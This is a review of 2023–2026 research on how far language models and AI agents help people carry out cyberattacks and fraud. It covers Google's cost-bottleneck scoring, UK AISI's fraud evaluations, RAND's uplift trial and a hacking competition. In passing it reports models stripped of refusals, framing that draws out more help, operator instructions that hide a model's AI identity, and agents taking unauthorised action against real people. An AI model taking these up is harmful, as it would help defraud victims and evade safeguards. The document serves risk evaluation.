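These judgements describe the models of 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. They are based on published research and a week-long trial in June 2023, in which four people, three of whom had never programmed, attempted hacking exercises using either GPT-3.5 or Google Search. The trial could reveal difficulties but was too small to measure an effect.

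A one-word answer can also summarize several different findings. Hamin and Scott answer "yes" for sophisticated attackers and social engineering, apparently because of faked voices and video. But they also cite two studies in which emails written by language models fooled fewer people than emails written by human experts.

The grid also gives every phase equal weight. If a phase takes an hour of a three-month operation, eliminating that hour hardly helps the attacker. Evaluators can't tell which kinds of help matter without knowing how much time, effort and money each phase takes.

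### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues set out to supply those weights. They think the main risk from AI in this field is that it could suddenly make it much easier to complete stages that used to be expensive, slow or, for less skilled attackers, impossible. For example, experts can take months to find a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that has no fix because the software's maker doesn't know about it.

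Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to the measurement of inflation. They want to follow the cost of a basket of typical attacks, as statisticians follow the price of a basket of typical goods. Each attack is divided into the seven phases of the Cyber Kill Chain. Evaluators choose the basket, find the bottlenecks in each attack, test a model on those bottlenecks, and combine the results into a "cost differential score". A high score would mean that the model could greatly change the economics of attacking.

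Rodriguez and colleagues chose the basket using more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had compiled the records from the use of Gemini, Google's AI model, by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. These were "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for well-resourced groups, often working for governments, that pursue their targets over long periods. They sought Gemini's help in every phase of an attack, including researching defence organisations during reconnaissance, writing more persuasive scam emails for delivery, and finding the sensitive documents in large stores of data at the end. Rodriguez and colleagues also used public databases of incidents, security companies' reports and advice from outside experts.

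The 12,000 records show what attackers wanted from a model, which may differ from what they got. They leave out groups that Google had not identified, ordinary fraudsters, and anyone who used another company's model. A large number of requests about one phase also does not prove that the phase is a bottleneck. Attackers may ask for help because a task is hard, because it is dull, or because they have heard the model does it well. A later update from the same team, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reports that attackers had become more productive in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development by the end of 2025.

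Rodriguez and colleagues selected attack types that are common, do serious harm, and seem likely to become easier with AI. Because the last criterion favors attacks that AI may help with, the sample cannot show how much AI helps with cyberattacks in general.

They count seven types. An earlier version of the paper describes six of them: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service until it fails), man-in-the-middle attacks (secretly intercepting communications), SQL injection (slipping commands into a website's database) and zero-day attacks. These categories are much broader than Cornish's tracks, and they overlap. Phishing is a way of getting in and malware is a tool, so a single crime may involve both. The paper gives one ransomware attack as an example of phishing and another as an example of malware.

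### What counts as a bottleneck

Rodriguez and colleagues first define a bottleneck in words, as a stage where the attacker faces serious hurdles and the defender has a better chance of stopping the attack. They want to consider the time, effort and specialised knowledge a stage requires, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. An appendix lists the bottlenecks for each attack type. For phishing, they are gathering information about the target, creating the malicious attachment or link, and getting it to the target. For malware, they include writing the program, avoiding detection, delivering it, keeping it installed and controlling it remotely. The malware list covers most of the attack chain, so it does little to help an evaluator decide what to test first.

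The revised version of the paper adds a survey in which ten experts estimated how many human-days of work each phase of 13 historical attacks would take. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars. They call a phase a bottleneck if it accounts for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

An invented attack shows how this definition works. It takes 100 days of labour at $1,000 a day, and an AI tool then does nine tenths of the weaponization (building the payload):

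| Phase | Cost before AI | Share | Cost with AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | $20,000 | 20% | $20,000 | 31% |
| Weaponization | $40,000 | 40% | $4,000 | 6% |
| Delivery | $8,000 | 8% | $8,000 | 13% |
| Exploitation | $12,000 | 12% | $12,000 | 19% |
| Installation | $3,000 | 3% | $3,000 | 5% |
| Command and control | $5,000 | 5% | $5,000 | 8% |
| Actions on objectives | $12,000 | 12% | $12,000 | 19% |
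| Total | $100,000 | 100% | $64,000 | 100% |

Before AI, the attack's four bottlenecks are reconnaissance, weaponization, exploitation and actions on objectives. The tool saves $36,000. A tool that did all of installation would save only $3,000, however well it performed in a test. This difference is a strong reason to weigh test results by cost.

The table also shows that the bottlenecks change as tools improve. Weaponization stops being one, and delivery becomes one even though its cost stays the same. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, likewise treats bottlenecks as limits that new tools may remove or shift, so analysts would have to repeat the exercise regularly.

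The 10% threshold is rather low. If an attack's costs were spread evenly over seven phases, each phase would account for about 14%, and all seven would count as bottlenecks.

In the survey, weaponization took the largest average share of the cost, 35.94%, followed by reconnaissance with 19.20%, which together make up 55%. The seven phase averages probably cover all 13 attacks, because they add up to about 100%. Some are also below 10%, which would be impossible if each average covered only the attacks in which that phase was a bottleneck.

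If so, a low average can hide a bottleneck. A phase could account for half the cost of two attacks and 2% of the cost of the other eleven. Its average share would be 9.4%, just under the threshold, yet anyone planning either of those two attacks would spend half their budget on it. An evaluator who looked only at the averages would leave it out of the tests.

### Whose costs the survey measures

The experts estimated how long the work would take a median Google expert. A state agency may employ people of about that standard, but most criminals are much less skilled. An estimate in days doesn't apply to a novice who would never finish the work, or to a gang that might buy the software instead. In the invented example, if a gang could buy a payload for $2,000, weaponization would make up only about 3% of its costs before it used any AI, and reconnaissance would rise to about a third.

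Each estimate also seems to depend on very few people. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes what appears to be the same exercise, in which the company's staff went through each attack with one or two experts. The averages are given to two decimal places, which is more precision than this method can support. Attackers don't publish how long their work takes, so there is little to check the estimates against.

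The choice of attacks matters as well. Google says it studied the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years, including espionage, targeted ransomware, attacks on critical infrastructure and worms (programs that spread by themselves). These attacks may have needed far more custom software than ordinary fraud. The scam on the sports club would have needed hardly any, and most of the work would have been research and writing. The survey therefore doesn't contradict Talos when it puts the largest cost in another phase.

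Like police files, a list of famous attacks leaves out failed attacks, so a phase that stops most attackers will look minor if it is cheap for the few who get through it. The total also excludes money laundering, because the Cyber Kill Chain ends on the victim's network.

### The tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced with much stronger models. They gave it 50 capture-the-flag challenges: 2 trivial ones to check that it could follow instructions, 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard. The model worked as an agent on a simulated system. It could issue one command at a time, see the result and try again, up to 30 times.

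It solved 11 of the 50. (An earlier version of the paper gives 12 in its summary, but the successes it lists, together with the two trivial tasks, come to 11.) The paper reports the results by skill as percentages. If each challenge belongs to one group, only one set of counts fits both the percentages and the total:

| Skill | Share solved | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security, or staying hidden | 40% | 6 of 15 |
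| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The groups were so small that one more success in reconnaissance would have doubled the score for that skill. A challenge also counted as solved even if the model usually failed it. The model succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%), and in only 5% of its attempts at one of the solved challenges. That may be enough for an attacker who can retry without consequences, but it is little use to an intruder whose first mistake sets off an alarm.

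The model made two main kinds of mistake. In long tasks, it eventually got a command slightly wrong, for example by inventing an option the program didn't have. On harder problems, it fell back on generic approaches or repeated small variations of the same one. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that it could neither carry out a whole attack nor give much help with a serious one. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) likewise thought the models of that time were unlikely, on their own, to give attackers breakthrough abilities.

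They also concluded, more surprisingly, that evaluators had concentrated on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and had underestimated how much AI could help attackers stay hidden. Their main evidence is the 40% score for operational security, which is weaker evidence than it looks. The six solved challenges are variants of two tasks, searching a large file system and encrypting one without setting off a detection system in either case. With information about how a simple detector worked, the model succeeded in 50% of its search attempts and 44% of its encryption attempts. Without that information, the rates fell to 5% and 10%. Against Wazuh, a real security product, it succeeded in 10% of its search attempts, with or without information about how the detection worked.

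The easier condition accounts for much of the apparent skill, though real intruders may sometimes know which product protects a network. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the high score partly to the format, since these tasks seldom required a long series of flawless commands. A model that makes fewer mistakes could therefore improve most on the skills where this one did worst.

### Where costs and test results part ways

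The model scored best at operational security, which matters most during installation and command and control, the two phases with the smallest cost shares in the Google expert survey. Its second-best skill was malware development, which belongs largely to weaponization, the most expensive phase. In reconnaissance, the second most expensive phase, it solved one challenge in nine.

An attacker's saving can't be calculated by multiplying the model's 30% solve rate on the malware challenges by weaponization's 35.94% share of the cost, which would give about 11%. Solving 30% of the challenges is different from doing 30% of the work, because the solved challenges may represent the quick parts of the job and the unsolved ones the parts that take weeks. Estimating the saving would require a human uplift study that recorded working time.

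Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed measures of this sort. Besides the success rate, they wanted to record how quickly the model, or a person using it, completed a task compared with people using other tools, how much expertise the user needed, and how easily the task could be repeated on further targets. They report only success rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The number of challenges in each phase also doesn't match the phase's cost very closely. The paper arranges 32 representative challenges by phase and describes the other 18 as variants of these. Eight of the 32 belong to exploitation and only four to weaponization, which costs the most. None of them involves deceiving a person, even though the basket includes phishing, and the four delivery challenges are all technical. The benchmark doesn't cover the message that the scammer writes in the fifth step of Talos' script, or the treasurer's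 reaction to it.

One explanation may be where the challenges came from. The revised paper says they came from an existing library, but the earlier version calls them purpose-built, and Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro says the company developed them with a third party. A bottleneck analysis can help evaluators choose exercises from an existing library, but it cannot supply ones the library lacks.

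It is still reasonable to ask about cost. A defender would learn even less from a bare score of 11 out of 50, and we can see where the survey and the tests disagree only because both use the same phases. But the results support only the claim that a particular model could perform certain tasks from certain phases, which is narrower than what the method is meant to show.

### The cost score and the later reports

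The cost differential score was meant to join the two halves, but the paper gives no value for it. Instead, the paper presents a heatmap, a grid of attack types and phases shaded to show how far AI might reduce the cost. The heatmap has no numbers, so nobody can use it to compare two models or to check whether a later model has made a particular attack cheaper.

Google extended the method in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. The experts who estimated the cost of each phase also estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Google used these estimates to interpret its test results and judge how well its safeguards would work. It had also regrouped the skills into reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security. But the report again gives its cybersecurity results as counts of solved challenges, without a cost score or an estimate of how much money an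 attacker would save.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them in the intended way. The model could search the web and had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough to count as solving it. Gemini 2.0 Flash had worked under tighter limits, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable.

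Google had expected the old challenges to become too easy for its models and had prepared 13 new ones, which simulate whole attacks and cover all seven attack types. In a typical one, the model has to explore a system, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and then exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, although it could do almost every hard task separately. An evaluator therefore cannot simply add up the savings estimated for each phase. Somebody has to use the result of one phase in the next, which a skilled attacker can do but a novice may not be able to. The RAND tests with novices suggest that later agents have closed much of this gap, and some risk modellers now try to combine the phases mathematically.

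Google's decision about Gemini 3 Pro did not depend on a cost score either. The model crossed an "alert threshold", an early warning that it may be approaching a level of ability at which it could contribute to severe harm if Google took no precautions. Experts reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached that level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the company's safety policy and is separate from the evaluation framework. It keeps this system of levels and thresholds and acknowledges that such assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

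In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed bottleneck analysis as a project for researchers. It also proposed a shared dataset of past operations that would record the attackers' abilities, aims and constraints, the type of target and the state of its defences. With enough cases, researchers could compare the experts' estimates with what attackers had to do, and draw up separate cost profiles for gangs and state agencies.

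## Testing language models stage by stage on fraud scenarios

Most fraud works by deceiving a person, which none of Google's challenges involved. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a study by Mai and colleagues that concentrates on deception. They asked language models for help with three crimes, from the first plan onwards, and graded the answers. They drew on crime-script research, including the Dutch comparison of business frauds and Wang and Kelsay's victim script of romance scams.

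### From single questions to whole crimes

The institute began this work a year earlier. In February 2025, the UK Government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The release listed fraud among the crimes that AI could enable.

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes an early test. Researchers collected questions that asked for help with crimes, added reworded versions, and put them all to various models. Another language model then graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. The test measured how readily models helped, but not whether an offender would gain much from the help. Each question was also separate, so the test could not track a crime through its stages.

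The agenda proposed fixing this by breaking crimes down into "load bearing activities", where AI might add a lot of risk. These are similar to what other researchers call bottlenecks. In mid-2025, UK AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* likewise looked for the critical stages where AI could make criminals more successful.

### Six stages and three crimes

Mai and colleagues based their model of fraud on British law and criminology. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a statement that they know is, or might be, untrue or misleading, in order to make a gain or expose someone else to a loss. The Act describes principles and intentions rather than methods, so a model based on it should not go out of date when offenders change their tools. The researchers also included the offences of possessing, making or supplying articles for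 use in fraud, which cover some of the preparation.

They divided the crime into six stages and matched these to categories that Microsoft had published in 2024 to describe hackers' use of language models:

| Stage | Kinds of AI help matched to it |
|---|---|
| Planning | Advice on strategy |
| Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance | Research on targets, their technical systems and software vulnerabilities |
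| Falsification | Social engineering |
| Engagement and execution | Social engineering; work inside a system after a break-in |
| Evasion | Avoiding systems that detect unusual activity; refining malicious code |
| Scaling | Writing software |

The researchers describe the match as approximate, and some categories suit hacking better than fraud. A romance scammer may never need a software vulnerability, for example, while the category "social engineering" has to cover both inventing a false identity and talking to the victim for months.

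The scaling stage has no counterpart in Cornish's universal script, which ends when the offender leaves. It lets evaluators ask about the shift Talos predicts from a few large frauds to many small ones. No stage is devoted to getting the money out, although questions about execution or evasion may touch on it. One reason may be that the stages start from a legal definition of fraud. Someone who makes the false statement with the required intent has committed the offence even if no money ever arrives, so the statute gives little guidance on money mules and laundering.

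The three scenarios are a romance scam, the impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. Each has three versions, for unskilled individuals, skilled individuals and organised groups. The questions are grouped into "long-form tasks", a format the institute had used in 2024 to evaluate AI as a scientific assistant. Each task is a conversation of twelve questions that follows the six stages in order.

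Police experts and policy officials reviewed the work in a series of workshops. They checked whether the stages and the likely uses of AI matched their experience, whether the scenarios were priorities, and whether the questions resembled what real offenders would ask. They also supplied examples for the grading scales and scored some answers. Their review makes it less likely that the scenarios were unrealistic. But police officers know most about reported frauds, and experts of the same kind helped decide what to ask and what counted as a useful answer, so the grading would probably not reveal anything they overlooked.

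### What the scores mean

Mai and colleagues ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models, using two scales from one to six. "Actionability" is how directly an offender could use the answer in a fraud, and "information access" is how far the answer goes beyond a basic web search. On information access, a two means the answer is roughly about as good as basic information on the internet, and a four means it gives detailed guidance, including troubleshooting, of a kind usually found only in specialist communities. On actionability, a four means the material is ready to use. Very few answers scored five or six, which required the model to carry out tasks by itself.

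| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| Three | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| Four or more | 5.6% | 7.5% |

The middle row is 100% minus the other two. UK AISI's own summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, concludes that the models give "limited practical assistance for fraud". The actionability scores support that conclusion better than the information access scores. About a third of the answers scored above two on information access, which means the grader thought they offered more than a basic search.

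The grader was a language model. Its actionability scores correlated strongly with those of human raters, but agreement on information access was weaker, so the second column is less reliable. A small error rate also matters more when high scores are rare. If the grader wrongly gave a four to 2% of the weaker answers, about a third of the answers it rated ready to use would be misrated. If it scored useful answers too low, it would miss them.

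The researchers put the first figure in the table between 88.3% and 88.7%. The range is narrow because there were many answers, and it applies only to these models and scenarios. Testing three other frauds might have produced a quite different figure. Mai and colleagues mention that models may have seen more training material about forged documents, a more common type of fraud.

### Willing models and able models

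An average over 14 models also differs from what an offender would experience, because the offender can choose the model. Two of the 14 were "uncensored", meaning somebody had retrained them to stop refusing harmful requests. This is possible with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. The uncensored models scored four or more on actionability in 22.5% of cases, four times the overall rate. They had little weight in the average because each appears only once in the list of models, which includes three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet at four reasoning settings each.

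UK AISI concludes that safety training, rather than capability, determines the risk of misuse. The results show that safety training matters a great deal. An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the highest average for actionability, ahead of far more capable models that often refused. But both uncensored models were small and all the most capable models had safeguards, so the study cannot show how useful a highly capable model without safeguards would be.

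That combination is becoming more likely. In July 2026 the institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its posts. The gap may be different for fraud. Still, the closed models in the fraud study date from 2025 or earlier, so open-weight models of similar ability, whose safeguards people can remove, may already exist.

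Safety training also explains less of the information scores. The uncensored models scored four or more on that scale in 10.7% of cases, not far above the overall 7.5%. The highest average, 3.11, belonged to Mistral Medium, which the researchers do not list as uncensored. Mai and colleagues write that even the most helpful models rarely went beyond the level of basic internet information, but this average is hard to reconcile with that. If almost no answer scored above four, more than half of Mistral Medium's answers must have scored three or four to produce an average of 3.11. (The averages for both Llama and Mistral Medium come from the way of asking that drew more help.)

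Among the six models that could reason at length before answering, longer reasoning tended to come with more helpful answers. The reasoning may have improved the answers, or the link may exist because refusing takes less reasoning than helping. Answers sometimes varied between runs, and one model refused a question in one run but gave technical details in another. An offender can keep asking, so an average score is a poor guide to what that person will eventually get. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of producing a usable answer, twenty attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

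### Which factors changed the answers

To separate the influences on a score, Mai and colleagues used ordered logistic regression, a statistical method for grades that have an order but no fixed distance between them. It estimates how much each factor changes the odds that an answer reaches a given score or higher. They then report a "span" for each factor, the difference between its most and least helpful setting. The spans are in log-odds, so raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the span gives the ratio between the odds:

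| Factor | Span for actionability | Odds multiplied by | Span for information access | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 4.82 | 124 | 2.98 | 20 |
| Framing of the request | 2.86 | 17 | 3.00 | 20 |
| Type of fraud | 1.92 | 7 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| Offender type | 0.35 | 1.4 | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| General jailbreak | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 1.0 |

If 1% of the least helpful model's answers were ready to use, the range across models implies that about 56% of the most helpful model's answers would be. Changing the offender type would raise the 1% only to about 1.4%.

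Models gave more help when the researchers made their requests look legitimate than when the criminal purpose was plain. General jailbreaks, which are standard texts meant to override a model's safeguards, made no clear difference.

The models gave the most help with chief executive fraud, followed by the romance scam and then identity theft, which involved more technical requests. Mai and colleagues suggest that legitimate and harmful requests are harder to tell apart when they involve social manipulation. Talos saw the same difficulty in business email fraud. The scores for identity theft may therefore be low because models recognise technical attacks more easily, rather than because they know less about identity theft.

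### No published result for any stage

Stage is missing from the table because the regression has no term for it. The formula includes the model, the type of fraud, the offender type, the framing, the jailbreak and three combinations of these. The appendices list the six stages, match them to Microsoft's categories and explain that the questions follow them in order. They also give more estimates for the regression's factors, but no score for any stage. No stage-level result from the study is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models helped more with planning a fraud or with avoiding detection.

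The questions and detailed grading rules are not public either. Mai and colleagues withhold them to avoid helping offenders, although verified researchers can request access. The risk of helping offenders is a good reason to withhold the questions, but a weaker reason to withhold six average scores. An offender might learn from those scores where a model is most useful, but defenders would also learn where to look.

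The institute could presumably calculate the scores, since each question was written for a particular part of the crime. They would need careful interpretation, because questions about evasion always come late in the conversation. One model cited the progression of earlier questions when it refused to answer. If scores fell towards the end, the earlier questions might have made the model more likely to refuse, rather than the model lacking knowledge about the later stages. Asking the same questions in different orders, or in separate conversations, would help to distinguish the two causes.

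The comparison would also rest on few questions. If the twelve questions are spread evenly, each stage has two per task, and its score could depend heavily on their wording. Even with a reliable score, some measure of the resources the stage requires would still be needed.

### What the offender types can show

The study compared models' answers to questions written for different types of offender, and found the answers about equally useful by the grader's standard. Mai and colleagues infer that models respond mainly to the act someone asks about, and much less to that person's technical skill. The study did not test whether AI helps novices and organised groups about equally.

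Equally good answers can produce very different uplift because offenders have different bottlenecks. An answer that scores three might even help an organised group more than one that scores four helps a lone novice, because the group has people who can finish a rough answer.

The comparison with web search is also the same for every offender, though an organised group could ask an experienced member or buy a tutorial on a criminal forum. In its agenda, UK AISI said it wanted to find uplift beyond what offenders can already do with the internet or the dark web, where many criminal markets operate. The fraud study's scale compares models only with basic search, which is easier to beat.

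The researchers also relied on experts' intuition about what a search would find, rather than measuring that baseline. The agenda included a plan to compare models with people using internet search, and Mai and colleagues recommend such a comparison for future work. Their study measures how useful the answers appear, so UK AISI goes further than the evidence when it concludes that the models provide limited "operational uplift". A trial with a control group could test that claim directly.

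Because the offender type made so little difference, evaluators who are only grading answers could probably use one version of each scenario and cover more types of fraud or ask more questions per stage instead. The offender types would matter again in a trial with people.

### Fixed questions, images, voices and agents

Every model received the same questions whatever it had answered before. This makes the models easy to compare, but a real offender would follow up a promising answer and abandon a useless one. *Helpful to a Fault*, a 2026 benchmark, instead uses an automated tester that draws up a plan for an illicit task and adapts its follow-up questions to the replies. AI judges record which phases the model has completed. The benchmark can therefore show how far a model got through a task, but two models may face different questions.

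The fraud study also covered only text. Mai and colleagues note that much reported AI-related fraud involves synthetic images and video. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, states that UK fraud reports identifying AI as an enabler rose by 370% in 2025–26 from the year before. The rise does not contradict the study, because these reports can include faked pictures and voices, and people may also have become quicker to suspect AI. The figure also does not show what share of all fraud involves AI.

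The institute promised tests of images and audio in both the agenda and the later account of its plans, and the later account also mentioned AI agents. None of the institute's posts up to 26 October 2026 reports a follow-up fraud study on any of these. It may have done such work without publishing it, since the agenda states that the full scope of its methods is too sensitive to release.

The nearest later study, UK AISI's *RealityTest* (June 2026), tested whether 17 text models and six speech models admit to being AI when someone asks, as a scam victim might. Its scenarios include financial scams and fake dating profiles. Asked directly, the text models admitted it between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. Models were less likely to admit it in the deceptive scenarios than in customer service. An instruction from the operator, who in a scam is the criminal,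 could also suppress most admissions. Only 31% of the people in the study asked directly, and participants were much less likely to ask in a dating scenario, perhaps for fear of offending a real match. Many romance scam victims would therefore not ask, and those who did might not get a true answer.

Voice matters especially for crimes such as the Dutch contract frauds, in which offenders usually made contact by telephone. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs* announced a partnership with the AI voice company to study how well people can tell a human from an AI in live conversation. According to ElevenLabs, the agreement runs for three years, and researchers will also examine whether people disclose more or less when they believe they are talking to an AI. The results would help explain what happens at the engagement stage, but the partners have not yet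 published any.

Agents could reach the top two levels of the scale, which require a model to act by itself. In July 2025 an international network of government institutes tried out ways of testing agents on fraud, but Singapore's institute led that work, while UK AISI led the work on cybersecurity. Testing an agent's ability to defraud people would require strict containment. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation it ran in July 2026 in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

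## Trials with people and tests of AI agents

Google asked experts what each phase of an attack costs, and Mai and colleagues graded models' answers about fraud, but neither team watched people attempt a crime with and without AI. Researchers can safely make that comparison if the targets are exercises. UK AISI commissioned a trial of this kind from RAND, and Aguirre and colleagues ran it from September 2025 to January 2026.

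### RAND's randomised trial

The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. They attempted exercises in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The exercises included three complete attack sequences, each made up of a series of questions. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half of the participants worked without AI.

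For whole sequences, the difference between the two halves was generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced it. Almost nobody completed the harder sequences in the eight hours they had, with or without AI. On the easiest sequence, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but chance could explain these differences too.

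Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each sequence, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, but did not help them equally with every later task.

The effect of an early gain on the share of people who complete an attack depends on the later stages. In an invented example, half of novices pass the first stage without AI and three quarters pass it with AI. If each of three later stages is passed by 80% of those who reach it, with or without AI, completion rises from about 26% to 38%, so a 25-point gain at the first stage becomes a 13-point gain in completion. If only 20% pass each later stage, completion rises from 0.4% to 0.6%. Technical participants who already pass the first stage nine times in ten have little to gain there, however good the AI is.

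RAND's trial gives more direct evidence about stages and offender types than the expert estimates or the graded answers do. RAND assigned AI access at random, so the two halves should have been similar in other respects. It also compared people of different skill levels and followed their progress through an ordered sequence. If novices' bottleneck is getting started, one would expect them to gain the most from AI, and to gain it early in the sequence.

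However, the trial was too small to establish that pattern. If 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and completion rose from 30% to 48%, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. AI might have had no effect, or it might have more than doubled the completion rate. Comparing novices' gain with that of technical participants is harder still, because both gains are uncertain. At similar completion rates, a trial would need roughly 1,700 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a gain of 18 points and a gain of 5. Few uplift studies are near that size. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

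AI may also help with the later questions even if the averages don't show it. If AI helps some weaker participants get past the early questions, they will lower the AI group's average on the later ones. Dividing the task into questions may also have given participants hints about what to look for next, which they would not get in a real network.

Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured how much a model helps when it sometimes refuses, and an offender with an uncensored model of the same ability might have gained more. The participants were also not offenders, risked nothing, and had only hours to work, while a real intruder might have months. Someone who expects to make money may need less encouragement from a chatbot to continue.

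### The Hack The Box competition

A much larger set of results comes from NeuroGrid, a competition that Hack The Box ran in November 2025 with 36 challenges in nine subjects. The analysis covers 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision, all of which attempted at least one challenge.

Mitchell describes the AI advantage among elite teams as 4.1 times as many completed tasks. In Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, the company's own report, that figure is a measure of speed. The distinction changes the answer to who gained most:

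| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, as a multiple of human-only teams' | AI teams' speed, as a multiple of human-only teams' |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

Experienced teams gained more in speed, while weaker teams gained more in the number of challenges they could solve. According to Mitchell, AI sometimes helped weaker teams solve more challenges, but those teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams because they often got stuck in unproductive loops. This pattern fits Rodriguez and colleagues' distinction between throughput uplift for people who can already do the work and capability uplift for people who cannot. It also fits the RAND trial better than Mitchell's headline does, although RAND found a larger gain in speed among novices.

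The teams in NeuroGrid chose whether to use AI, although Hack The Box calls it a "controlled comparison" and Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* repeats the description. Suppose AI has no effect, strong teams solve 30% of the challenges and weak teams solve 10%. If 60% of the teams that use AI are strong, compared with 20% of the others, the AI teams will average 22% and the human-only teams 14%, so AI will appear to raise the solve rate by more than half.

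Comparing only elite teams doesn't remove this problem, because Hack The Box ranked teams by their results in the same competition. A mediocre team that AI helped into the top 5% counts as elite. RAND's novices and technical participants differed in skill regardless of their results in the trial. The number of challenges also limits how far ahead a top team can get. If the best human-only teams solve 30 of 36 challenges, AI teams can solve at most 20% more, so the ratio has to fall near the top even if AI helps everyone. The elite comparison may also involve very few teams. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, it had only six AI teams.

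The 3.2 also depends on how the company calculated it. For each challenge, Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate, and then averaged the ratios. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that very few teams solved. For example, if AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human-only teams solve it 20% of the time, and the rates for another challenge are 4% and 0.5%, the ratios are 2 and 8. Their average is 5, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only about twice as high. Among NeuroGrid teams that completed at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that completed none would raise the ratio to about 2.7.

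The accounts disagree on the average effect on speed. Hack The Box reports that, among all teams that solved anything, AI teams were 43% faster, whereas Help Net Security reports that they were slightly slower. Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training and addresses its report to heads of security who might buy that training.

NeuroGrid still shows what some teams could achieve with the agents of late 2025. AI teams solved 42.6% of the easiest challenges, compared with 19.1% for human-only teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. But the challenges were separate exercises in subjects such as coding and forensics, so the results do not correspond to the stages of an attack.

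Better records of how people use AI would help explain results like these. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour contest in which researchers logged participants' exchanges with an AI assistant and ran autonomous agents on the same new challenges. That design can show what people contribute beyond what an agent does alone. Detailed evidence about beginners is still scarce. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) examines how an AI agent helped a single novice student.

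### RAND's retest with agents

The AI in RAND's trial was out of date by the time RAND published the trial in May 2026. A month later, Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, and the model fees for the whole set came to less than $20. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

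Almost none of the human participants had completed the harder sequences in eight hours, even with a chatbot. RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that were beyond both novices and fairly skilled users in 2025. This is a reasonable inference, but the retest included no novices. A beginner might misread the agent's output or fail to notice that a process has stalled. A trial that randomly assigned novices either an agent or a chatbot would measure the difference properly.

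The retest also suggests that the onboarding bottleneck RAND found for novices may have lasted less than a year. In the first trial, novices had to learn enough to get started, and AI seemed to help with that. With an agent, getting started mostly means installing a program. Sperisen and colleagues note that some people may still find this daunting but can ask a chatbot for help.

One agent also used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. A real attacker could do the same on a computer that its owner had only partly repaired. Evaluators also need to restore the target completely between runs, or the second model's score will partly reflect the first model's work.

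### Counting steps on a cyber range

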